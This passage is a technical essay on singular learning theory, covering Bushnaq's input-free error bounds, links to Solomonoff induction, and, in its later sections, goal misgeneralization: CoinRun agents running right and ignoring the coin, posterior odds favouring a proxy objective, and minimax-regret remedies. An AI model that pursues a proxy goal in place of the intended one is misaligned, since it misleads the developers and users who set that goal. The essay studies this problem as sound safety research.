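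One possible reason is that they switched off random units in networks trained with dropout, and added noise to the weights of the other networks, instead of sampling from the Bayesian posterior. They also measured gaps in accuracy, while the theory concerns log loss. The benchmark therefore tests a practical stand-in for WAIC's penalty, and its results neither confirm nor contradict Watanabe's theorem.

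## Is there a bound that needs no assumption about how inputs are drawn?

The λ/n law requires test inputs from the training distribution, and the bounds based on M require training data that cover the test inputs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for Bayesian learning in neural networks that needs neither condition and holds for any sequence of inputs. AIT stands for algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs. The bound limits the total error of a learner that keeps receiving correct labels and updating on them, so it gives no useful guarantee for a model that stops learning after training.

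### The bound for programs

The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. Suppose the data come from a program whose shortest version is C bits long (its Kolmogorov complexity). The Bayesian average over all programs gives every possible sequence at least 2^(−C) times the probability that the true program gives it. The average's total log loss is therefore at most C bits more than the true program's, however long the sequence is.

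*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with the first such result, a bound on the total squared distance between the two sets of predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the theory assumes only that the data come from some computable probability distribution.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so Bushnaq considers a version limited to programs of T bits that run within fixed time and memory, all with equal prior weight. Shorter programs still get more weight in total, because a program that needs only C of its T bits can fill the rest with anything. The resulting 2^(T−C) programs behave identically and together hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior. The true program may be too slow to be included, but for any included program that needs C bits, the learner's total loss is at most that program's total loss plus C.

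### The bound for networks

For neural networks, parameter vectors take the place of programs, and prior volume takes the place of counting. Choose any reference parameter w* and a tolerance δ. Let S be the set of parameters whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most δ, for every possible input and every label. The cost of the reference is

C(δ) = log( 1 / prior probability of S ).

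With a uniform prior on a box, which Bushnaq assumes, this is the logarithm of the volume of the box divided by the volume of S. He notes that other priors, such as normal ones, work too. The bound states that after n labelled inputs,

total log loss of the learner ≤ total log loss of w* + nδ + C(δ).

The proof is short. As the learner moves through the sequence, the product of its predicted probabilities for the labels is the marginal likelihood Zₙ, the integral of the prior times the likelihood. The integrand is never negative, so integrating only over S gives a smaller number. Inside S, each factor is at least e^(−δ) p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w*). Hence

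Zₙ ≥ e^(−C(δ)) e^(−nδ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w*),

and taking minus logarithms gives the bound.

No step of the derivation averages over the inputs, so the bound holds however they are chosen. Bushnaq averages over labels that the true rule generates, but the inequality holds for each sequence of labels without that averaging. It holds even if an opponent picks each input and label after seeing the learner's previous predictions. The bound only compares the learner with w*, so it is weak if w* predicts badly.

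When w* reproduces the true rule, averaging over the labels gives a tighter version. Let S now be the set of parameters whose divergence from the true rule is at most t at every input. Because minus the logarithm is convex, the loss of an average over S is at most the average loss over S. The expected total error is therefore at most nt minus the logarithm of the prior probability of S. This version also covers normal noise, where the log-probabilities of two predictions can differ by any amount but their divergence is finite.

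### Matching everywhere costs more than matching on average

The volume V(t) that defines λ counts every parameter with K0 < t, including those that are badly wrong on inputs that q0 leaves out. Membership of S requires a match on every input. When w* is the true rule, S is therefore contained in the set that defines V, and its cost is at least as high. (An early version of Bushnaq's post had this the wrong way round, and a later one corrects it.)

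The earlier model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂ + noise, with x₂ = 0 in training, shows the difference. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, a and b keep their standard normal priors, and the zero function is both the truth and the reference. A parameter matches the reference if its mean prediction is within δ of zero, which keeps the divergence at or below δ²/2.

On the training inputs, the condition is |a|b² ≤ δ. The parameters that satisfy it have the volume computed earlier, with λ = 1/4 and a tolerance of order δ², so the negative log volume grows as ½ log(1/δ). On all inputs, the condition is |a|(b² + 1) ≤ δ, which requires a to be close to zero whatever b is, so the negative log volume grows as log(1/δ).

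The table gives the costs in nats. The last column is the cost of matching on all inputs plus nδ²/2, which is ½ when n = 1/δ².

| δ | Cost, training inputs only | Cost, all inputs | n = 1/δ² | Bound on total error over any n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 2.95 | 100 | 3.45 |
| 0.01 | 2.04 | 5.25 | 10,000 | 5.75 |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 7.56 | 1,000,000 | 8.06 |

Bushnaq asks whether C(δ) generally behaves like λ′ log(1/δ) for small δ, with λ′ as a counterpart of λ. The right comparison is between λ′ and 2λ, because he measures tolerance in log-probability, while λ is defined using divergence, which is roughly the square of the difference in log-probability. In a regular model with d parameters, λ′ = d and λ = d/2, even though the inputs haven't changed. In the two-parameter model, λ = 1/4 and λ′ = 1, so λ′ is still larger than 2λ = 1/2.

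Taking the supremum of the loss over inputs instead of the average can also raise the coefficient λ when the set of inputs stays the same. For the hidden unit y = a·max(0, x − b) + noise, with inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, the average loss gives λ = 1/3, as before. The largest loss at any input is proportional to a²(1/2 − b)², which gives λ = 1/2. The average loss gives a smaller coefficient because, when b is close to 1/2, the unit is active on only a small fraction of inputs, so the loss there has little effect on the average.

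### How much larger is λ′ in real networks?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ′ for a real network, but there is reason to expect it to be much larger than λ. In logistic regression on images where 100 pixels are black in every training example, the weights on those pixels don't affect K0, so they add nothing to λ. But matching the reference on all images, including those where the pixels light up, requires all 100 weights to be within a multiple of δ of the reference's. This adds 100 to λ′ and, at δ = 0.01 with standard normal priors, more than 460 nats to the complexity term. Unused weights like these harmed the Bayesian networks of Izmailov and colleagues on noisy digits.

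Bushnaq notes that leaving out inputs the learner will never meet, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound. If no future image lights up the 100 pixels, they add nothing to the bound. The bound then depends on an assumption about the inputs again, but a weaker one than q0 = q1. Some restriction of this kind is often unavoidable. If x₂ in the two-parameter model could be any real number, only the line a = 0 would match everywhere, and because that line has zero volume, the bound would be infinite.

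He also asks whether the Langevin sampling that estimates λ could estimate C(δ). The sampler uses average losses on batches of data, and a supremum over all possible inputs is not an average. One workaround is to average over a broad distribution of inputs, using the network's own outputs as the labels. In the two-parameter model this would find the right coefficient if, for example, x₁ and x₂ were each −1 or 1 at random, because the average loss of every parameter would then be at least half its worst-case loss. For the hidden unit with b near 1/2, this approach would underestimate the coefficient. In an image classifier, the answer would also depend on the choice of broad distribution.

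### An updating learner and a frozen predictor

For the two-parameter model, the table gives a bound of 5.75 nats on the total error over any 10,000 inputs, so the expected error exceeds 0.1 nats on at most 57 of them.

Now suppose that the first 10,000 inputs have x₂ = 0, as in training, and that x₂ is −1 or 1 at random in the next 10,000. The learner still sees the correct output after each prediction. By the bound with δ = 0.01, its total error over all 20,000 inputs is at most 5.25 + 1 = 6.25 nats. The shift adds little error because a few examples with nonzero x₂ are enough for the learner to find that a is near zero. If the learner starts the second phase with the noise-free limiting posterior, its total error on the first m new inputs is at most ¼ log(1 + m), or 2.3 nats for m = 10,000. The factor ¼ is the difference between the coefficients of the two volumes, measured in divergence,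 which are ½ for all inputs and ¼ for the training inputs.

If training stops after the first 10,000 examples, the total error has no such bound. A single parameter drawn from the frozen posterior loses about 0.27 nats on each new input, close to the limit of 0.25 found earlier. This adds up to about 2,700 nats over the second 10,000 inputs, and twice as many inputs would double it. The average over the frozen posterior loses less, but still at least 0.033 nats per input in the large-sample limit, or 330 nats over 10,000 inputs.

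| Learner, after 10,000 training examples without x₂ | Total error on the next 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Posterior that keeps updating | at most 6.25 nats, including the error during training |
| Frozen posterior average | about 330 nats |
| One parameter from the frozen posterior | about 2,700 nats |

Both learners had the same training data and the same posterior when the shift began, so they would make the same prediction for the first input with x₂ present. They differ only because one receives further labels.

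The bound holds even if the training data don't favour the right rule. Suppose the true rule is y = x₂ + noise, which is indistinguishable from pure noise when x₂ = 0. The reference is then a = 1, b = 0. Its term in the bound is about 8.3 nats at δ = 0.01, so the updating learner's total error over the 20,000 inputs is at most 9.3 nats. A parameter from the frozen posterior would lose about 0.75 nats on each input with x₂ present.

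A limit on the total also does little to constrain the error on any single prediction, since the whole total could come from one input. Once learning stops, good predictions on past inputs do not guarantee good predictions on a different kind of input. If the inputs arrive in random order from one distribution, the total bound does imply that a predictor frozen at a random point has a small expected error on the next input, but this is the setting of the λ/n law, where the new input resembles the old ones.

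### Networks that learn from their context

A model with fixed weights can still be an updating learner. A language model, for example, can adapt to a new task from the examples in its prompt. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies what happens to the Solomonoff-style guarantee when such a model only approximates the Bayesian average. Training sequences come from many environments, each a probability distribution over sequences, and environment μ has prior weight w_μ. A perfectly trained model predicts like the Bayesian average over environments, so its total squared prediction error in environment μ is at most a constant times log(1/w_μ), as in Solomonoff's result.

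Suppose instead that the model's expected log loss on whole training sequences is up to η bits above the minimum. Li and Teng prove that its total squared error in environment μ is then at most about

1.1 × ( log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ ).

With η = 0.01 and w_μ = 10⁻⁶, the first term in the brackets is about 20 and the second is 10,000. They show that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example is an environment that always produces one fixed sequence of bits, whose opening has very low probability under the Bayesian average. They alter the model to guess at random for a long stretch after that opening. The training loss hardly changes, because the opening almost never occurs in training. In the rare environment it always occurs, and the model makes the same kind of error at every step of the stretch, even though it receives the correct bit after each guess.

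The extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments with the training prior. If the distribution shifts so that no environment becomes more than R times as likely as it was in training, Li and Teng's error bound is of order log R + Rη. R plays the same role for environments that M plays for inputs, and the bound is useless when new tasks had no weight in training. For a trained network, the Solomonoff-style guarantee therefore also depends on coverage, in this case of tasks. Bushnaq's bound avoids this because it assumes exact Bayesian updating.

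### Are networks just another programming language?

The similarity between the two bounds suggests that learning with networks and learning with programs may be nearly the same thing. Bushnaq states this as two conjectures.

Conjecture 1 is that a learner over programs, on a machine with enough time and memory, predicts as well as any network parameter w*. Its excess loss would be at most C(δ), plus the length of a program that describes the network architecture, plus a tolerance on each input for δ and for rounding. Conjecture 2 is that, conversely, a Bayesian learner over network parameters predicts as well as any program, with excess loss of at most the program's length plus a term for building the machine out of weights. If both were true, switching from programs to networks would add little more loss than switching from one programming language to another.

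He expects something like the first to hold, since a computer can simulate a network. He thinks the second is false in general, because a family of polynomials counts as a network under his definition and polynomials cannot simulate a computer. He originally thought that the ability to simulate a computer would be enough, and tried without success to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

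In a discussion below *From SLT to AIT*, a reader asked whether recurrent networks would work. Bushnaq had not tried them, but he explained the obstacle. Short programs get a large share of the prior because their spare bits can take any value. In his construction, neurons store the program's bits, and a large negative bias can switch off a spare neuron. The neuron's other weights can then take almost any value, but the bias has to stay very negative and the weights must not outweigh it. Shortening the program therefore frees less volume than the conjecture requires, and the program's length enters the bound with a factor above 1.

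Daniel Murfet criticized an earlier sketch of the argument, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, which Bushnaq has since marked as superseded and containing many mistakes. Murfet argued that Kolmogorov complexity is central to Solomonoff induction only because the hypotheses form a countable list, with the complexity built into their prior weights. In a model with continuous parameters, he said, the prior affects only a constant term, while the learning coefficient λ sets how fast the total error grows with log n. Bushnaq replied that a recurrent network with a uniform prior already favours short programs, through the weights they leave unused. He agreed that describing λ as "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity had been misleading, and that simulating a program gives only an upper bound on λ.

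The two-parameter model is consistent with Murfet's point about growth. In this model, C(δ) keeps rising as δ shrinks, so the bound on total error grows with log n, whereas Solomonoff's bound is constant.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a result close to Conjecture 1. For any computable Bayesian model that meets certain smoothness conditions and never gives an outcome a probability near zero, they construct one fixed program that approximates the model's marginal likelihood Zₙ. The program draws a parameter from the prior gradually. At step t it narrows the region that contains the parameter until the log-probability of any outcome varies by at most about 1/t² within it, then samples an outcome from the centre of the region. The rounding errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the program's probability for a sequence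 of any length is within a factor of about 5.2 of Zₙ.

Solomonoff's average includes this program, so the average's log loss on any sequence is at most that of the Bayesian model plus a constant. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and satisfy Watanabe's conditions, the bound contains the term λ log n. But the theorem applies to sequences of outcomes without separate inputs, and to programs without limits on time or memory. Bushnaq's Conjecture 1, which is stated for a machine with limited resources, remains open.

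The evidence on Conjecture 2 is less favourable. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. It proves that the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function, measured in units of that precision, approaches K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The single best network under a penalty on large weights is therefore close to the one that a preference for short programs would choose. But Conjecture 2 concerns the whole posterior, and Musat's preliminary work suggests that posteriors under common priors, such as normal ones, are unlikely to match the posterior over programs.

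A different prior may do better. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that transformers admit training objectives whose minimizers compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the model's resource limits are relaxed. Musat describes their approach as choosing a prior that weights parameter settings by the algorithmic complexity of the function they compute. The preference for short programs then comes from the chosen prior, whereas Conjecture 2 requires it to arise from a uniform prior over the weights.

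## What can be said about which objective a network has learned?

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a network can learn one that its developers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act in ways that collect reward, the learned rule can amount to a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Singular learning theory predicts which of two goals the posterior favours, given the learning coefficients and the training data. It does not identify which goal was intended or how bad the consequences of pursuing the other would be.

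### An agent that learned to run right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the agents reached it reliably. On test levels with the coin in a random place, they still ran skilfully to the right end and usually ignored the coin.

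An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so a success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a rerun, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

To find out what the agents were pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin.

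A little variety in the coin's position during training largely removed the problem. The agents went for the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere at test time.

Langosco and colleagues test whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second that it follows a fixed table of responses to what it sees. In a 20 × 20 grid, paths to the square where the goal had been during training had an average negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the first fits them better. Paths that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, and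 the test correctly classed them as a failure of capability. The comparison uses only behaviour and does not locate a goal inside the network. Neither does the calculation below, which treats an objective as a region of parameters whose networks behave alike.

### Posterior odds between two objectives

Suppose that the intended objective A and a proxy B correspond to two separate regions of the optimal set. Both regions have zero training loss, so their free energies differ only in complexity and in terms that stay bounded as n grows. If both have multiplicity 1, then

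log( posterior probability of B / posterior probability of A ) = F_A − F_B ≈ (λ_A − λ_B) log n + c,

where c contains the effect of the prior and a random term from the sample. With λ_A = 50, λ_B = 45 and n = 1,000,000, the first term is 5 × 13.8, or about 69 nats. That is odds of 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of the proxy.

The constant c can still be large. If the prior density at A is twice the density at B in each of 100 weights, c favours A by 100 log 2, which is also 69 nats and cancels the difference. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan, Murfet says the constant term mattered at the sample sizes his group used in experiments on a toy network.

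*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison between a simple, misaligned region and a complex, aligned one. The misaligned solution there also has a higher training loss, but the posterior can still put more mass near it while n is small.

To see how long this can last, let B cost 1 nat on a fraction 0.0001 of the training data, the examples on which A and B disagree. The training loss is then 0.0001 at B and zero at A. Leaving out c, the advantage of B is

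5 log n − 0.0001 n.

This is zero when n/log n = 50,000, which happens at about n = 670,000.

| n | Expected examples on which A and B disagree | Evidence for A from these examples (nats) | Complexity advantage of B (nats) | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 46 | B by 45 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 5 | 54 | B by 49 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 58 | B by 48 |
| 670,000 | 67 | 67 | 67 | about even |
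| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 69 | A by 31 |

The table gives averages over samples. With unit normal noise in the outputs, the evidence from 67 such examples has a standard deviation of about 14 nats. A deviation of that size moves the crossover by about 150,000 examples in either direction.

The expected error on the training distribution is 50/n for a learner confined to region A and 0.0001 + 45/n for one confined to region B. The two errors are equal at n = 50,000, where B's advantage in free energy is largest. Between 50,000 and 670,000 examples, the posterior still favours the proxy, even though the intended objective would predict better on the training distribution. This is because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, including the early ones, on which a learner confined to A did worse.

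The crossover comes at a much smaller n if more examples separate the two objectives. If B has 1 nat of extra loss on 2% of the data, the same share as the training levels with random coins, the crossover is at about n = 1,900 with the same coefficients. CoinRun agents are not Bayesian learners with these coefficients, but the calculation is consistent with the large effect of including a small share of levels with random coins.

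The formula also requires B to be a local minimum of the training loss. If the loss falls steadily along some path from B to A, the posterior can move gradually along that path instead of jumping.

### What the odds leave open

λ, n and the training loss do not determine which region the developers intended. If they had wanted the simpler rule, the same 69 nats would favour the intended rule.

The odds also don't measure how much loss the proxy incurs after a shift. If A and B agree on every training input, B could incur 0.1 nats or 10 nats of loss on each new input without changing the odds. The training loss doesn't determine this amount. The earlier two-parameter models with ax₂ and with bx₂ have the same K0 but different limiting test losses, so no quantity calculated from K0 and the prior can distinguish them.

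Suppose training stops at n = 500,000 in the crossover example, and the frozen predictor is then tested only on inputs where A and B disagree. Its expected error rises from 0.00019 nats to about 1 nat. The density ratio M is 10,000, so the bound M·G0 is 1.9 nats, which is correct but rules out very little. By Bushnaq's bound, a learner that kept receiving correct outputs would leave region B after a limited total loss.

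### Regret in place of loss

The free-energy formula concerns a model that predicts outputs, whereas CoinRun agents act and receive rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to such agents. The loss is the regret G(w), which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy with parameter w. The return of an episode is its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

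An agent's data depend on its own behaviour, so the training distribution changes as the agent learns. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, as in reweighting for covariate shift. Let τᵢ be the record of episode i, which the policy with parameter wᵢ produced, and let g(τ) be the best expected return from the starting state minus the return of τ. The estimated regret is

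Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ) ] g(τᵢ),

where q_w(τ) is the probability of the episode under policy w. The environment contributes the same factors to both probabilities, so these cancel, and the weight depends only on the action probabilities of the two policies. The generalized posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβGₙ(w)), where β > 0 sets how strongly regret counts. With β = 1, the free energy of a small neighbourhood of a local minimum w0 is

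Fₙ = nGₙ(w0) + λ log n + terms of smaller order than log n.

If policy 1 is simpler but has the higher regret, the posterior switches from policy 1 to policy 2 at about the n* that solves

n* / log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G(w₁) − G(w₂)).

This is the crossover equation from above with regret in place of log loss.

The theorem assumes that no episode can return more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. The assumption fails in a game of chance, where a lucky episode can beat the best policy's average return. A proxy that training penalizes is at most a local minimum of the regret, and at a local minimum the theorem also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimate. Elliott and colleagues note that this condition needs checking in each case.

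Rewards also have no natural scale, whereas log loss has a fixed scale because it comes from probabilities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the regret gap, which cuts n* by about half. The formula therefore predicts the number of episodes before a switch only if there is an independent way to set β.

### Simple policies first

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative prediction that training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In their environment, a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid is rewarded for reaching cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They trained a 15-layer convolutional network by policy gradient, which changes the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The grid has only 14,520 states, so they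 could calculate the regret exactly.

At intermediate α, training went through three main phases:

1. The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and takes the cheese on the way if a shortest path allows it.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

The estimated local learning coefficient, with regret as the loss, rose sharply at each transition while the regret fell. Across 25 networks trained with α = 0.6, the estimate averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases. Later in the third phase, the estimate fell while the policy barely changed, which suggests that training was finding simpler weights for the same behaviour.

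In phase 2, the agent pursues a proxy goal before it learns the intended one. Elliott and colleagues note that stopping one run at about the 2,000th update would have left an agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. They suggest that goal misgeneralization may be a case of the posterior favoring a simple policy over a better one. Their results at the extremes of α agree with this. With α = 0, the network learns to go to the corner, since nothing in training penalizes it. With α = 1, the corner has no special status and the corner phases do not appear.

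The experiment is an easy case, however. With α = 0.6, the cheese is placed at random in most episodes, so the proxy loses a noticeable amount of reward during training. In the crossover example, the proxy lost only 0.0001 nats per example, and a developer watching the loss might not notice. The estimates also vary widely across networks, with a standard deviation of 5.7 in phase 1, 47 in phase 2 and 85 in phase 3. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between networks, but an error of only 5 in the difference between two coefficients changes the odds by a factor of n⁵, which is 10³⁰ at a million examples. The estimates can show that one phase is more complex than another, but they are not yet precise enough to decide between two objectives with similar coefficients.

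Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, approach the problem without Bayesian learning. They consider two kinds of game levels: those where pursuing the proxy is also best for the true goal, and those where it can lower the return on the true goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the second kind makes up at most a share ε of the training distribution. They prove that some policy then comes within ε of the best expected return in training and fully pursues the proxy after deployment, because it loses at most 1 on each level of the second kind and nothing on the others. The theorem shows that a nearly optimal agent may pursue the proxy, but not that training will produce such an agent. The learning coefficients address this second question, at least for a Bayesian learner.

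Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret and to train the agent to do well on those. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. In terms of the crossover, the adversary raises the share of examples on which A and B disagree. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization, while current regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases. The guarantee holds only if the training process can generate the high-regret levels and the reward is correct on them. So it also depends on coverage of the possible levels, but not on how often they occur.

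### Gradient descent gives one network

The odds between A and B describe a posterior, but developers train a single network by stochastic gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues regard the exact relation between the posterior and stochastic gradient descent as an open problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. Murfet told Filan that he does not expect a solution soon.

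The evidence that gradient descent and the posterior are related comes mainly from networks that learn in stages. In a small model of how networks store more features than they have neurons, Murfet says gradient descent seems to do what the posterior would. He also describes language models with about three million parameters, whose training divides into four or five stages that the loss curve barely shows. Preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, a much larger model, look similar at a high level. Deep linear networks that start from small weights first learn a low-rank approximation of their target and then add ranks, which raises the learning coefficient. The gridworld results extend this pattern to reinforcement learning.

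These observations fit a Bayesian account, but a learner could acquire simple patterns first for other reasons. They also do not show that gradient descent switches solutions at the same sample size as the posterior. A posterior can shift its mass from B to A as soon as the free energies cross, however far apart the regions are, whereas gradient descent has to move through the weights in between. If B is a local minimum with a high barrier around it, a network that settled there early may remain there long after n = 670,000. According to Murfet, the posterior's preference is a reasonable prediction to test when two solutions are close and training selects one of them at a single step, but if they are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, which is much harder to translate into Bayesian terms.

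Filan points out another difficulty. Changing the scale of the initial weights can change whether a network learns new features, whereas the prior affects only the constant term of the free energy. Murfet had not studied the question but speculated that the constant term might account for the effect at realistic sample sizes. If so, the leading terms are not enough to predict what a practical network learns.

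In the earlier experiments on corrupted digits, the Bayesian average and the single trained network had almost the same accuracy on clean digits but very different accuracy on noisy ones. Posterior odds alone are therefore not enough to predict how a deployed network will behave.

### Why the theory might help with distribution shift

Murfet argues that most methods for aligning models, including training on human feedback, work by changing the data. He fears that the patterns developers add this way are shallower than patterns such as reasoning and planning, which explain much more of the data. A large shift in distribution might then break the shallow patterns first, leaving a capable system without the intended values. He credits Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, with the underlying concern that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Murfet hopes extensions of the theory will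 help by measuring how robust each learned structure is. He calls this a motivating story without much support so far.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that tests on familiar data cannot show what a network will do on other data, because two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs differently. This is possible because the optimal set contains several rules. They also argue that a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure could provide the information these tests lack. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) states this as the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss around a network reflects the algorithm it has learned.

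When the new inputs have zero probability in training, the geometry of the training loss cannot be enough to identify the objective a network has learned, because models with the same K0 also have the same geometry. One can still measure the geometry with other data. Elliott and colleagues point out that in their gridworld one can estimate a trained network's coefficient with a different mixture of cheese positions from the one used in training. But someone must choose the relevant data and have a correct loss for them.

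For small shifts, Hoogland proposes a first-order approximation. Suppose the training distribution changes from q0 to (1 − h)q0 + hq′. The derivative at h = 0 of the posterior average of some property ψ(w) is −nβ Cov_w[ψ, L′ − L0], where L0 and L′ are the average losses on q0 and q′. Hoogland calls this derivative a susceptibility. Like PCIC, it uses a posterior covariance. He reports that such measurements group related images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and help to find the parts of a language model that copy earlier patterns. The derivative describes the effect of learning from the altered data, not of showing new inputs to a frozen predictor. It can also miss a switch between objectives. In the crossover example at n = 500,000, the posterior probability of A is about 0.00000017. Adding another 0.0001 to the share of examples on which A and B disagree gives A nearly all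 the posterior probability, but the first-order approximation predicts a rise to only about 0.000009. Practical estimates are made near one set of trained weights, so the other objective's region does not enter the covariance at all.

### Criticism and replies

Joar Skalse, who criticized singular learning theory in a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted one objection in the interview. Filan asked what a low learning coefficient implies for things people cared about before they heard of the theory. He noted that an explanation of generalization depends on how parameters translate into functions, which a count of redundant parameters does not show.

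A one-parameter example supports the objection. The model y = u³x + noise describes straight lines through the origin. If the true slope is 0, the training loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ = 1/6. For any other true slope, λ = 1/2. The model y = (1 + u³)x + noise describes the same lines, but now slope 1 has λ = 1/6 and slope 0 has λ = 1/2. The favoured rule therefore depends on how the parameters encode the lines. The theory works out the consequences of that encoding, but it doesn't explain why the rules that a real architecture favours should also hold outside the training data.

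Murfet's reply is modest. If one knows two qualitatively different solutions and can estimate their coefficients, the theory predicts which of them the posterior prefers, and one can test whether gradient descent does the same. He adds that the local learning coefficient is useful even without a link to the posterior, because it measures how the loss responds to perturbing the weights. If the coefficient keeps tracking the development of structure inside networks, he expects the missing proof to matter less. This is a good defence of the coefficient as a research tool, but it doesn't help determine which objective a network has learned, since a network can have well-developed structure whether it has learned a proxy or the intended goal.

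Other critics object that λ depends on the true data distribution, which nobody knows. Defenders answer that large networks can fit even random labels, so any explanation of why they generalize has to refer to the data. The defenders have the better argument for generalization within the training distribution, and the sampling methods can estimate λ from data. Under a shift, however, because λ depends on the distribution, a value measured on q0 describes only how objectives compete on q0.

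Murfet also warns against equating a low coefficient with a short description. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, two AI safety researchers, drew worrying conclusions about learned objectives by reasoning about learners that favour short programs, and Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized such arguments as overconfident. Murfet accepts the argument as a reason for experiments but thinks description length is the wrong measure. In a model of noisy Turing machines that he studied with William Troiani, the coefficient can also depend on whether a program still works when some steps go wrong, so a longer program that tolerates errors can have a lower coefficient than a shorter one that does not. So even if "go right" takes fewer words to state than "go to the coin", it may not have the smaller λ.
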